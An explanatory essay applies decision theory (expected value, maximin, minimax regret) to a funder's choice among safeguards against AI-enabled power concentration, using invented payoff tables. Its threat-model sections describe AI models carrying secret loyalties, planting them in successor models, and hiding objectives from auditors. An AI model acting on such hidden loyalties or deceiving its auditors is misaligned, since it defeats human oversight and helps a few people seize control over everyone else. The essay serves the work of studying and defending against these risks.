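# Choosing Safeguards Against AI-Enabled Power Concentration Under Deep Uncertainty: Minimax Regret, Robust Decision Making and Hedged Portfolios

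## What a funder is choosing between, and why the future is hard to predict

A funder wants to keep advanced AI from giving a few people lasting control of a society. The funder has a fixed budget to spend on several safeguards, which are measures meant to make that outcome less likely or less lasting. But there is no agreed account of who might take power. It could be the head of an AI company or a president, or control could shift gradually to whoever owns the machines, without anyone in particular seizing it. A safeguard that would prevent one of these outcomes might do nothing about another, or even make it more likely.

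The funder wants to prevent power concentration, in which a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a funding call that closed in July 2026, uses almost the same wording ("durable control over the lives of everyone else"). Great fortunes and ordinary authoritarian governments can be harmful, but they don't meet this definition. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* divides the extreme form into three parts: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so firmly established that nobody can contest or reverse it. This last part is entrenchment, which means that power becomes very hard to remove or contest once a group has gained it. It deserves separate attention because a country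 can recover from a seizure of power that never becomes entrenched.

### Why AI changes an old problem

Rulers and plotters have always needed many people to cooperate. A dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981 and sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. But these small forces won because the rest of the army stood aside, which is also a kind of cooperation. Coups are very rare in mature democracies because soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

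Civilian undertakings also need many workers. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the Manhattan Project's workforce at 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon's at 1.5 million. All of those people had to find the work acceptable enough to turn up.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. They study AI-enabled coups, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters, and they identify three risk factors.

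The simplest risk is AI that is loyal to institutional leaders. An army that replaces soldiers with robots has to decide whose orders the robots follow, and a head of state who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably claim that authority. If the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle what happens when the two conflict, the robots will carry out some illegal orders. A war scare and a rushed deployment would be enough to put an army in this position, even if nobody had planned a coup.

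Secret loyalties take more deliberate work. A secretly loyal system appears to serve the institution that runs it while furthering someone else's interests. The authors think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would do the same to its successors, until compromised systems were running inside the government and the army. By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide an objective, though the deception in those experiments was basic and easy to discover.

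Exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities is dangerous even if no army ever deploys an autonomous weapon. Companies use their new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. A chief executive or senior official at the leading company might then demand unmonitored use of the best systems. With that access, they would be better at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy than anyone in a position to object.

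These factors reinforce one another. An executive with openly loyal research systems can use them to plant secret loyalties, and a president with exclusive access to a superb AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Every part of Davidson and colleagues' argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and militaries rely on AI. They describe what could become possible but make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, so a funder still has to guess how often anyone would attempt it.

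### Slower routes

Besides a coup, 80,000 Hours describes two slower ways that power could become concentrated, the first of which is economic. A democratic government has selfish reasons to look after its citizens, since healthy and contented people work, pay taxes and seldom rebel. Those reasons would weaken if automation made most labour worth little and AI companies paid most of the tax. The government might still hold elections but cater mainly to the companies.

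The other process is the decay of the information environment, which leaves people unable to tell what is happening and so unable to organise against it. AI development goes on in secret, events move too fast to follow, and citizens come to rely on AI advisers whose advice may favour the firm that built them, even if nobody intended it to.

Recent history gives some support to the slow version. According to the political science reviewed in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), democracies now erode more often because executives enlarge their own powers than because of classic coups. The paper also describes how officials can still sign decisions when the AI infrastructure around them has already fixed which decisions are feasible. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that they can strengthen coercion and weaken accountability in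 both democracies and autocracies. It also found that the features responsible are not necessarily tied to advanced or even accurate AI, which is evidence that erosion can begin with present technology. It is much less certain that erosion would continue until a small group controlled everyone else, and 80,000 Hours doubts that a degraded information environment could lead to that outcome without the other forces.

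However power becomes concentrated, AI may make it last. Regimes have tended to end because the leader dies, lieutenants defect, citizens strike or rebel, or a rival state pulls ahead. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could remove each of these threats. Systems trained on a leader's values could go on applying them after the leader dies. Loyal systems could replace the lieutenants. Automated farms, factories and police would leave citizens with no labour to withhold. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could shut out rivals. A society might also come to depend on the AI so completely that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

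### Three scenarios

A hypothetical funder considers three scenarios, each a possible course of the transition to advanced AI.

In the *company takeover*, insiders at a leading AI company gain control. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines a chief executive who uses an unmonitored AI assistant to get round the company's security and builds personal loyalty into successive generations of models. Once those models are widely used, they help steer public debate and neutralise competitors through government-ordered mergers. No electorate chose the people who could do this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading such firms (Fortune, 2026).

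In the *executive takeover*, a head of government seizes control by building on powers the office already has. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers in full because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would lift that limit, so a leader could prosecute opponents selectively or watch them closely. The leader might also replace officials with AI that puts presidential directives first, and bring AI development under central control in the name of national security. The coup may happen gradually, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the line between democratic backsliding and an executive coup is blurry.

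In *gradual entrenchment*, economic dependence and a poor information environment shift control step by step to a small circle of owners and officials, without anyone seizing power. By the time most people object, they have few ways left to resist. Gradual disempowerment, a related idea that CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought to a general audience, also includes futures where AI systems hold the power and no human does. Those futures fall outside the definition of power concentration.

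Three scenarios are a simplification, and not everyone would pick the same ones. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous forecast, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes with only a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. The invented funder has no scenario for the first, and the second falls partly under company takeover and partly under executive takeover.

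### Three safeguards

The funder can pay for work on any of three safeguards. *Company audits* are government-backed audits of AI companies for secret loyalties. A model with a hidden allegiance may pass every test of its behaviour, so the auditor also examines its internal workings, the training data, the code that produced the data and the record of who changed that code, because planting a sophisticated loyalty may take unusual methods that leave traces. A digital fingerprint of the finished model, stored in several safe places, then lets people check that nobody has altered it. Access is the weak point, because an executive with something to hide can refuse it by citing security or trade secrets, so the audits need government backing. AI executives signed a commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026, but Görgen complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that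 it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A government-backed audit could provide both powers. It could still fail if the company's AI were much stronger than the auditor's, since the company might hide a loyalty that the auditor could not find.

*Government limits* restrict the state's own use of AI, through procurement rules and law-following AI. Procurement rules set what a government may buy and on what terms. They can require military systems from several independent developers and a command structure in which no single person directs enough machines to stage a coup, and they can forbid the use of state AI for a party's advantage. One advantage of contract terms is that a head of government cannot rewrite them alone. Developers train law-following AI to refuse illegal orders, as human officials could,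 so that automating a ministry does not remove this check. It is hard to decide what counts as illegal, and to do so in time. Longview Philanthropy asks whether a system should refuse an order that looks valid on its face but that a court would probably strike down later. Applying the law literally leaves loopholes that a leader with a superhuman legal adviser is well placed to find, but interpreting it more freely leaves constitutional judgement to software, which many people would also oppose.

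*Watchdog tools* are strong AI systems for courts, legislatures and journalists. If a government runs on AI agents and the committee overseeing it has a dozen human staff, the committee will fall behind, whatever its formal powers. With good tools, the same staff could search millions of agent logs for a suspicious pattern or analyze a novel legal argument overnight. Longview Philanthropy imagines the equivalent of an expert research team for every judge, journalist and legislative staffer, and expects the market to undersupply it. Davidson and colleagues similarly urge companies to share strategic capabilities with auditors and representatives of all political parties, so that no leader has far better advice than the people meant to check that leader. Watchdog tools can provide useful early warning regardless of who is gathering power. But tools built on a compromised company's models could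 mislead their users at a critical moment, and a court that spots an abuse still needs somebody to enforce its ruling.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers houses against fire faces ordinary risk. It does not know which houses will burn, but it knows from decades of claims roughly how many will, what a fire costs and how much a smoke alarm helps, so it can expect to set about the right premium. If it covered the first settlement on Mars, it would face deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the scenarios, their probabilities or the effects of acting. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, experts would disagree widely about the odds of the dangers they did list, and no one has tried the alarms on Mars.

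A funder can't be confident about which scenarios to consider, how likely they are or what effect acting would have. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built five scenarios from only two variables (whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control development) and gave each two possible endings. The probabilities are also uncertain. The forecast from nonplus has wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, while the experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours disagree about whether seizure of power, economic forces or interference with information matters most. On the effects of acting, 80,000 Hours says nobody knows yet what works, because so few people have tried anything. It also warns that stronger oversight of AI companies could make a power grab easier for government officials. There are no past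 AI-enabled coups against which to check any of these judgements.

The funder does know enough about mechanisms to distinguish two kinds of safeguard. A targeted safeguard, such as company audits, works mainly against one route to power. A cross-cutting safeguard is one the funder expects to help in every scenario considered, and watchdog tools are the most obvious candidate. Audits might be by far the best purchase if the threat comes from inside an AI company, but if it comes from a president, the same money might do more good supporting judges and reporters. The choice between the two kinds depends on how much better the targeted safeguard does in its own scenario, how much worse it does in the others, and how much the funder trusts any estimate of which scenario is most likely.

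## Scoring each safeguard in each scenario

A funder can compare safeguards using a decision table with a row for each safeguard and a column for each scenario. Each cell shows the safeguard's payoff, which is the number of percentage points by which it reduces the chance of lasting power concentration in that scenario, for a fixed budget. The hypothetical funder's table is below, and all nine numbers in it are invented.

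| Safeguard | Company takeover | Executive takeover | Gradual entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 10 | −4 | 1 |
| Government limits | −2 | 8 | 2 |
| Watchdog tools | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The 10 means that if insiders at an AI company had, say, a 40% chance of gaining lasting control, spending the whole budget on audits would lower it to 30%. The −4 means that the same audits would backfire in the executive takeover, raising the chance of lasting power concentration by four percentage points. Doing nothing would score zero in every column.

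### What a payoff measures

Many seizures of power don't last. V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that tracks democracy with the help of thousands of country experts, looked at periods of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In 46% of them, democracy broke down and then came back, on average within about five years of the start of the decline. But with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its previous level after declining for more than a decade. A safeguard that keeps courts and elections working after a coup could therefore be worth as much as one that makes the coup harder, and a funder who scored only whether the coup happened would miss this.

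The scenarios also need to leave the outcome open. If the funder defined the company takeover as insiders gaining permanent control, no safeguard could change the outcome, and every payoff in that column would be zero. So the scenario has to be that insiders at a leading company are in a position to take over, but may still fail or lose control later.

"Doing nothing" means that the funder keeps the money while everyone else carries on. Governments may start auditing AI companies anyway, and other funders may pay for watchdog tools, so the payoff is only the difference that this budget makes. The payoff can't exceed the risk itself, so no safeguard can take ten percentage points off a 6% chance. A judge who says that a safeguard "halves the risk" has not yet given a payoff, because halving a 40% chance takes off 20 points while halving a 6% chance takes off three.

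### Choosing the scenarios

A new column is worth adding if it could change how the safeguards compare. A takeover led by a company's chief executive would differ in many details from one led by its head of research, but each safeguard would probably score about the same in both, so one column can cover both.

Executive takeovers vary more. Friesen and Riedl (2025), in *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding*, coded 1,170 attacks on democracy in 14 countries whose elected leaders were eroding it, including Hungary, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea. Courts put up some resistance to 27% of the attacks when the ruling party lacked a majority in the legislature, 14% when it had a majority and 5% when it held two-thirds of the seats. If courts seldom resist a leader with that much support in the legislature, better research tools for judges may achieve little. A funder could therefore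 reasonably split the executive takeover into two columns. The hypothetical funder uses one to keep the table small, and scores watchdog tools with both kinds of leader in mind.

The choice of columns can also skew the result. Suppose a funder who favors audits replaces the company takeover with three near-identical columns, for a chief executive, a rogue engineer and a faction on the board. Audits now come first in three columns out of five, instead of one out of three. Their average payoff rises from 2.3 to 5.4, while the average for watchdog tools stays at 3, though nothing about the world has changed. Attaching probabilities to the scenarios would prevent this, because the three new columns would have to share the probability of the old one. But if the funder leaves out the executive takeover, the only column in which audits backfire, no calculation on the remaining columns can show that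 harm.

One precaution is to settle the list of scenarios before scoring begins, and to ask critics of each safeguard to describe a plausible future in which it would do badly. If no scenario on the list resembles that future, the funder adds one that does.

Political history offers another check. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, identify three ways executives have enlarged their power: capturing the legislature, bypassing it to appeal directly to voters, and seizing power outright. They add a path of elite collusion, which erodes democracy without necessarily concentrating power in the executive. Elite collusion is the closest historical parallel to gradual entrenchment, and a reason to think the gradual entrenchment column would belong in the table even if it did not suit watchdog tools.

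### Why some payoffs are negative

The minus signs come from an argument Rose Hadshar made in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 18 December 2025. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked whether work on one part of the problem might make another part worse. Hadshar thought it might, most clearly with measures against power grabs, because some may only change who is most likely to seize power.

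One of her examples is auditing models for secret loyalties. She imagines a well-meaning company that hides a loyalty in the models it supplies to the government, so that it can deactivate them if officials try to use them to seize power. An audit that exposed the loyalty would remove this check. Government oversight of AI companies risks helping an abusive official.

It would be odd to rely on the hidden switch, because a company that could disable a government's AI could also extort the government. But audits could weaken companies in more ordinary ways. Government-backed auditors would learn how the leading models work, and a president could threaten a hostile audit if a company refused an improper request. The hypothetical funder scores the backfire at −4 for these reasons. If the two takeovers were equally likely and audits only moved risk from one to the other, the backfire would be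 −10. The funder chose −4 on the guess that audits would prevent more risk than they moved.

Audits score 10 in the company takeover because secret loyalties are central to that route and audits look for them directly. They don't score higher because an executive might deny the auditor access or own AI that could outwit the auditor. Audits score 1 in gradual entrenchment, which doesn't require secret loyalties, because they might still catch a model that steers its users towards its maker's interests.

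Government limits backfire less, scoring −2 in the company takeover. Hadshar argues that governments will have to deploy AI, because otherwise they will fall behind the companies, which will then get what they want. Procurement rules and law-following AI could slow that deployment, but a rule that requires several suppliers makes it harder for any one company to plant loyalties throughout an army. The limits score 8 in the executive takeover because they preserve the possibility that a person or an AI system will refuse an illegal order. They score 2 in gradual entrenchment, where they would reduce the state's dependence on a single supplier but would not affect the rest of the economy.

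### The case for watchdog tools, and the case against

Hadshar also argues, cautiously, that cross-cutting safeguards deserve priority. She says so little research exists that people should keep several threats in mind and avoid settling on one too early. But if she had to pick a single area, it would be "epistemics", the ability of people and institutions to make sense of what is happening, which would help them both resist a coup and notice a slow economic takeover. She also suspects that power grabs will often come at the end of a long, messy process. By then the world may have changed so much that today's plans for protecting the US government from a coup no longer apply.

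This is a good reason to expect positive payoffs in many columns, but it doesn't establish how large they are. Hadshar is more confident about broad objectives than about particular tools, such as AI for fact-checking or forecasting. She also wrote the 80,000 Hours survey of the problem, so her interview and the survey should not count as two independent opinions. One of her reasons, that better public understanding would help with other problems caused by AI, doesn't raise any score in this table because the payoff counts only power concentration. A funder who cares about those other problems should widen the outcome measure before scoring anything, and then apply it to every safeguard.

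Watchdog tools can also backfire, and a funder should take this danger as seriously as the danger from audits. Hadshar's example is a coordination tool, which would also help people who want to stage a coup. Software that searches government logs for signs of abuse could also search civil servants' messages for signs of disloyalty. A legal assistant that helps judges find flaws in emergency decrees could help the president's lawyers avoid those flaws. A company could use a reporter's investigative software to investigate the reporter's sources. Restricting the tools to courts, legislatures and journalists would help only until someone else got a copy.

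Whether the tools do more good than harm depends largely on who would have had something similar anyway. A president or the head of an AI company will probably have excellent AI whatever the funder does, while a court might not, so the tools narrow the gap between them. But plotters without privileged access, such as a group of colonels, could gain more from a public release than the people trying to stop them would.

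The hypothetical funder thinks watchdog tools narrow the gap in all three scenarios. They score 4 in gradual entrenchment, where people lose power partly because they don't notice it happening and institutions may have time to act on a warning. They score 3 in the company takeover, because reporters and legislators might spot the scheme but might also be using tools built on the company's own models. They score only 2 in the executive takeover, because the executive controls many of the people who would enforce a court's ruling and could easily copy the tools. A somewhat more pessimistic view of dual use would turn that 2 into a negative score, and watchdog tools would then no longer count as cross-cutting.

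### What history can supply

Nobody can look these payoffs up, but ordinary coups offer a starting point. Nearly half of coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, and rulers have tried to lower that figure with many measures, known as coup-proofing. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examined the policies that protected regimes in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers drew on groups with special loyalties to them, created armies parallel to the regular one, set up internal security agencies, encouraged expertise in the regular army and funded all of this generously. These policies weakened the military because resources went into protecting the regime.

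*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) tested one such policy, counterbalancing, across many countries. Counterbalancing uses other armed forces, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, to offset the regular military. Using data on security forces over time and sixteen case studies, the paper found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it hard for the plotters to coordinate. But counterbalancing is not associated with fewer attempts, and an attempt is more likely in the year after a new force is created. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2020) attributes new attempts to resentment within the regular army. Part of the increase may instead arise because rulers are most likely to create a new force when they already fear a coup.

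A safeguard can therefore make takeovers less likely to succeed but more likely to happen, and a judge who thinks only about success will overrate it. For the two takeover scenarios it helps to break the risk into parts:

chance of lasting control = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × chance that the result lasts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attempt is 80%, the chance that it succeeds is 50%, and the chance that the resulting control lasts is 50%. The chance of lasting control is then 20%. A safeguard that cuts the chance of success to 40% would lower the total to 16%, a payoff of 4 percentage points, if nothing else changed. But if it also provokes people into acting, raising the chance of an attempt to 90%, the total is 18% and the payoff is only 2 points.

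The right defence also depends on who is attacking. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa and found that the most efficient way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers lead it, because the two groups have different incentives, opportunities and capacities. Of all the research on coups, this gives the most direct support for scoring a safeguard separately in each scenario. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the same region from 1950 to 2013, found that sophisticated coup-proofing kept rulers in office longer, but that their risk of falling to a coup stayed high. Some of a safeguard's apparent benefit may therefore come from delaying a takeover rather than preventing it.

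Research on democratic decline is closer to the executive takeover scenario. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) identified 96 episodes of substantial decline in 64 democracies between 1900 and 2019. In any given year, a healthy democracy had about a 98% chance of not entering one. Once a decline had begun, democracy survived in only 19 of the 84 completed episodes, or 23%. Democracies with strong judicial constraints on the executive were more likely to avoid decline and to survive it. The researchers found no similar link for legislatures, and they make no firm causal claims.

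Friesen and Riedl's data on individual attacks show a similar pattern. Governments fully carried out 70.6% of the attacks, and their opponents completely blocked only 11.2%. Friesen and Riedl scored each attack 0 if the government fully carried it out, 0.5 if opponents partly blocked it and 1 if they completely blocked it. They estimated that the score rises by 0.524 when courts go from no resistance to maximum resistance. The same change raises the score by 0.323 for the bureaucracy, 0.279 for the legislature, 0.173 for domestic civil society and 0.088 for protesting citizens. Against the 114 most severe attacks, only courts and the bureaucracy made a statistically significant difference.

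These figures support spending on courts, and perhaps on the journalists and legal groups around them. Judges resist more when civil society is active, probably because civil society groups bring the cases. But the figures can't go straight into the table as payoffs. If the relationship is causal and watchdog tools moved the courts a tenth of the way from no resistance to full resistance (an invented figure), the average score would rise by about 0.05. That estimate applies to a single attack, in countries the researchers chose because their leaders were already attacking democracy. At most, it makes a payoff of 2 in the executive takeover scenario more plausible than a payoff of 20.

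Knowing which institutions weaken first might show a funder where watchdog tools are most urgent. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) compared 31 indicators of accountability in pairs across 69 completed episodes of decline to see which tended to fall earlier. Checks by courts and legislatures generally weakened first, then those by the media and civil society, and finally elections. Their later version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), finds the same order in 63 episodes. V-Dem's policy brief, however, reports that leaders typically attack the media and civil society first.

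The two accounts may measure different things. In Friesen and Riedl's data, more than half of all attacks were on the media, civil society or civil liberties, but most of these were narrow in scope, whereas attacks on institutions were rarer and more severe. A leader could harass newspapers for years without lowering a country's scores as much as a single law that packs the courts would. Sato and colleagues also found that decline tends to start with the media and civil society in countries with long democratic experience. A funder in such a country would have some reason to equip reporters first, though the evidence is too mixed to justify neglecting judges.

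### What changes when AI replaces human supporters

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who were able to refuse. Counterbalancing works because some soldiers resist, but two robot armies trained to obey the same president would not resist each other, even with separate chains of command. Friesen and Riedl include soldiers who refuse anti-democratic orders in their measure of bureaucratic resistance. Automation would remove that resistance unless the systems follow the law, which strengthens the case for scoring government limits at 8 in the executive takeover scenario. It also weakens the case for watchdog tools in that scenario, because courts depend on the same officials.

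Coup-proofing protects whoever is in power, including dictators, so from a funder's point of view much of it helps rulers entrench themselves. AI would make it cheaper, since a ruler could buy loyal systems instead of relying on a limited supply of loyal people. The military weakness that Quinlivan describes might also disappear, since loyal AI systems need not be less capable.

The figures on recovery are probably too optimistic for the same reason. V-Dem credits most recent recoveries to some combination of courts, elections, opposition parties, protest and the press, all of which a leader with advanced AI might weaken. Successful recoveries also tended to begin within one electoral cycle, and AI could let a leader entrench themselves faster than that.

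The company takeover scenario has the least historical evidence, because none of these datasets includes a company that took over a state. The closest evidence is Friesen and Riedl's finding that opponents were less likely to block attacks in which oligarchs took part, but there were few such attacks. So the 10 for audits, the largest payoff in the table, also relies most on argument.

### Asking several judges

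Most of the scores have to come from judgement because there is so little history to go on, so a funder should ask more than one person. Engineers who work on AI security, constitutional lawyers, former officials and scholars of coups are likely to notice different things. But few people have studied AI-enabled power concentration, and many of them have read the same handful of reports, so five experts from one circle may offer little more information than one. People seeking the funding can explain their proposals but should not score them.

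V-Dem has long turned expert opinion into numbers. According to Friesen and Riedl, its managers ask fairly specific questions, label the possible answers clearly and use a statistical model that allows for each expert's reliability and strictness. Scholars still disagree about whether the experts have become more pessimistic as talk of democratic backsliding has spread. A funder with six judges can't correct for their scoring habits statistically, but it can first have them all score a few historical cases to see who tends to give high or low numbers.

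For each cell, a judge assumes that the scenario is under way and estimates the chance of lasting power concentration without the funder's money, then with it. The payoff is the difference. Judges should not lower a payoff because they find the scenario unlikely, since the funder accounts for that probability separately and would otherwise count it twice. They should give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They also need to agree on what a range means, for instance that the true value should fall inside it four times out of five. The judges first work alone, then read one another's reasons and revise their answers in private, so that the most senior person doesn't decide the result.

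Suppose that three judges score audits in the executive takeover, with these invented results:

| Judge | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −7 | −2 |
| B | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| C | −4 | −1 | 3 |

The average best guess is −4, the number in the decision table, but Judge C thinks audits might even help. When the judges compare reasons, they find that Judge A expects an independent AI company to stand up to an abusive president, so A thinks weakening the company does real damage. C expects any company to give in to whoever controls its contracts and licences, which would leave little resistance for audits to weaken. The funder can investigate this disagreement, for example by looking at how companies have responded to improper government demands.

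An average hides how much the judges disagree, since best guesses of −16, −4 and 8 would have given the same result. So the funder should keep each judge's range, reasons, and first and revised answers next to the table. For this cell, the full span is −12 to 3. When ranges are this wide, small differences between cells, such as the 3 and the 2 for watchdog tools, mean very little. The funder should spend any further research time on cells whose ranges cross zero, because the judges can't yet say whether the safeguard would help or do harm in those cases.

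## Comparing single safeguards by expected value, worst case and regret

Once the judges have settled on three scores for each safeguard, the funder has to use them to choose one. There are several rules for doing this, most of them from the early 1950s, and they don't always lead to the same choice. Splitting the budget raises separate questions, so here the hypothetical funder spends all of it on a single safeguard.

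Before applying any rule, the funder can discard dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that people should discard such options. Keeping the money is dominated because it scores 0 in all three scenarios, while watchdog tools score 3, 2 and 4. None of the three safeguards dominates another, because each comes first in one scenario. Dominitz and Manski see reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no single best one.

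### Expected value and equal probabilities

The expected value of a safeguard is its average payoff, weighted by the probability of each scenario:

expected value = (probability of scenario 1 × payoff in scenario 1) + (probability of scenario 2 × payoff in scenario 2) + …

Suppose the funder gives the company takeover a 50% chance and the other two scenarios 25% each (invented figures). Audits then have an expected value of 5 − 1 + 0.25 = 4.25, compared with 1.5 for limits and 3 for watchdog tools, so the funder funds audits. Other probabilities would favour other safeguards, and the probabilities at which the best choice changes matter a lot to anyone considering putting most of their money into one safeguard.

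A funder with no idea of the probabilities could treat the scenarios as equally likely. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, trace this "principle of insufficient reason" to Jacob Bernoulli, who died in 1705, though the rule usually carries the name of Pierre-Simon Laplace. With three scenarios, the funder adds up each row of the decision table and divides by three:

- Company audits: (10 − 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.33
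- Government limits: (−2 + 8 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2.67
- Watchdog tools: (3 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3.00

Watchdog tools come first because each of the other safeguards gains less in its own scenario than it loses in the others. Audits beat watchdog tools by 7 points in the company takeover but trail by 6 in the executive takeover and 3 in gradual entrenchment. The lead is small, however. One of the three judges gave audits −1 instead of −4 in the executive takeover, and with that score audits would average 3.33 and come first.

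Luce and Raiffa also object that the result depends on how the funder divides the future into scenarios. Earlier, listing three near-identical company takeovers as separate scenarios moved audits to the top of the table.

### The worst case

Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst payoff is highest:

choose the safeguard with the largest value of (lowest payoff in any scenario)

The worst payoffs are −4 for audits, −2 for limits and 2 for watchdog tools. The worst-case rule therefore picks watchdog tools, the only safeguard that never backfires. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed the rule, thought it reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or the person choosing does not know them, according to Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Leonard Savage, another statistician, called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" in his 1951 review of Wald's book.

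Luce and Raiffa compare an option that yields either 0 or 100 with an option that always yields 1. Maximin selects the sure 1, and would still do so if the 1 were reduced to 0.00001 and the 100 raised to a million. In the funder's case, maximin would rank a new safeguard with payoffs of 30, 1.9 and 30 below watchdog tools, because its worst payoff is 1.9 and theirs is 2.

Maximin also discourages experiments. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) found that, in the problems it studied, maximin preserves the status quo regardless of the data. Even a small possibility that the new treatment is worse rules it out. Maximin would also reject audits and limits if watchdog tools were unavailable, since both have negative worst payoffs and keeping the money scores zero.

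A less obvious difficulty is that the choice depends on what the funder counts as a payoff. The decision table counts the change the funder makes. But the funder could instead look at the risk that remains. Suppose that without the funder's money the chance of lasting power concentration is 40% in the company takeover, 20% in the executive takeover and 10% in gradual entrenchment (more invented numbers). This is what would remain after each purchase:

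| Safeguard | Company takeover | Executive takeover | Gradual entrenchment | Highest remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 30% | 24% | 9% | 30% |
| Government limits | 42% | 12% | 8% | 42% |
| Watchdog tools | 37% | 18% | 6% | 37% |

A funder who wants to minimize the highest remaining risk now buys audits, although no payoff has changed. Maximin on payoffs guards against doing harm, while maximin on the remaining risk guards against the most dangerous scenario, even if the funder's money makes another one worse. "Preparing for the worst case" can mean either rule, so the phrase alone doesn't identify which one a funder used.

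The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a softer rule in 1951, in notes for the Cowles Commission, an American research group, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes. It gives some weight to the best payoff as well as the worst. Call the weight on the worst payoff α, a number between 0 and 1:

score = α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff)

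With α = 1 this is maximin, and with α = 0 only the best payoff counts. Luce and Raiffa suggest finding α by asking a simple question. Here the funder might ask what guaranteed reduction would be as good as a safeguard that gives a reduction of either 10 percentage points or none, with no idea which. If the answer is 3 points, α is 0.7. Audits then score 0.2, limits 1 and watchdog tools 2.6.

All three safeguards score exactly 3 when α is 0.5, a coincidence of the invented numbers. Watchdog tools score highest when α is above 0.5 and audits when it is below, so limits never win outright. The choice therefore depends on whether the funder gives more weight to the worst case or the best, which is a matter of temperament as much as evidence.

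Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything except an option's best and worst outcomes. If one option is worth 1 in ninety-nine of a hundred scenarios and 0 in the last, and a second is worth 0 in those ninety-nine and 1 in the last, the rule ranks them equally. Most people would take the first option, but Luce and Raiffa point out that this preference assumes the ninety-nine scenarios are together more likely than the one, which someone in complete ignorance can't know.

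### Regret

Savage offered a different remedy for Wald's pessimism. Regret is the gap in a scenario between an option's payoff and the best payoff available there:

regret = (best payoff any option achieves in that scenario) − (this option's payoff)

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the funder's table the best payoffs are 10, 8 and 4, and subtracting each safeguard's payoffs from them gives the regrets:

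| Safeguard | Company takeover | Executive takeover | Gradual entrenchment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 0 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Government limits | 12 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Watchdog tools | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

Audits have a regret of 12 in the executive takeover because the funder would miss the 8-point reduction in risk that limits offer and add 4 points of risk. Limits also have a regret of 12 in the company takeover, where the funder would miss a 10-point reduction and add 2 points. Watchdog tools are not the best choice in either takeover, but their regret is below 12 in both.

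Unlike maximin, regret does not depend on the starting level of risk. Luce and Raiffa explain the idea with a bonus. Suppose somebody promises a person $10 if a certain state of the world occurs, whatever the person chose. The bonus gives no reason to choose differently, but it can change maximin's answer because it may change which payoff is worst. It leaves every regret unchanged because it adds the same amount to every option's payoff in that state. For the same reason, a funder who works with the remaining risks of 30%, 24% and so on gets the same regrets as before.

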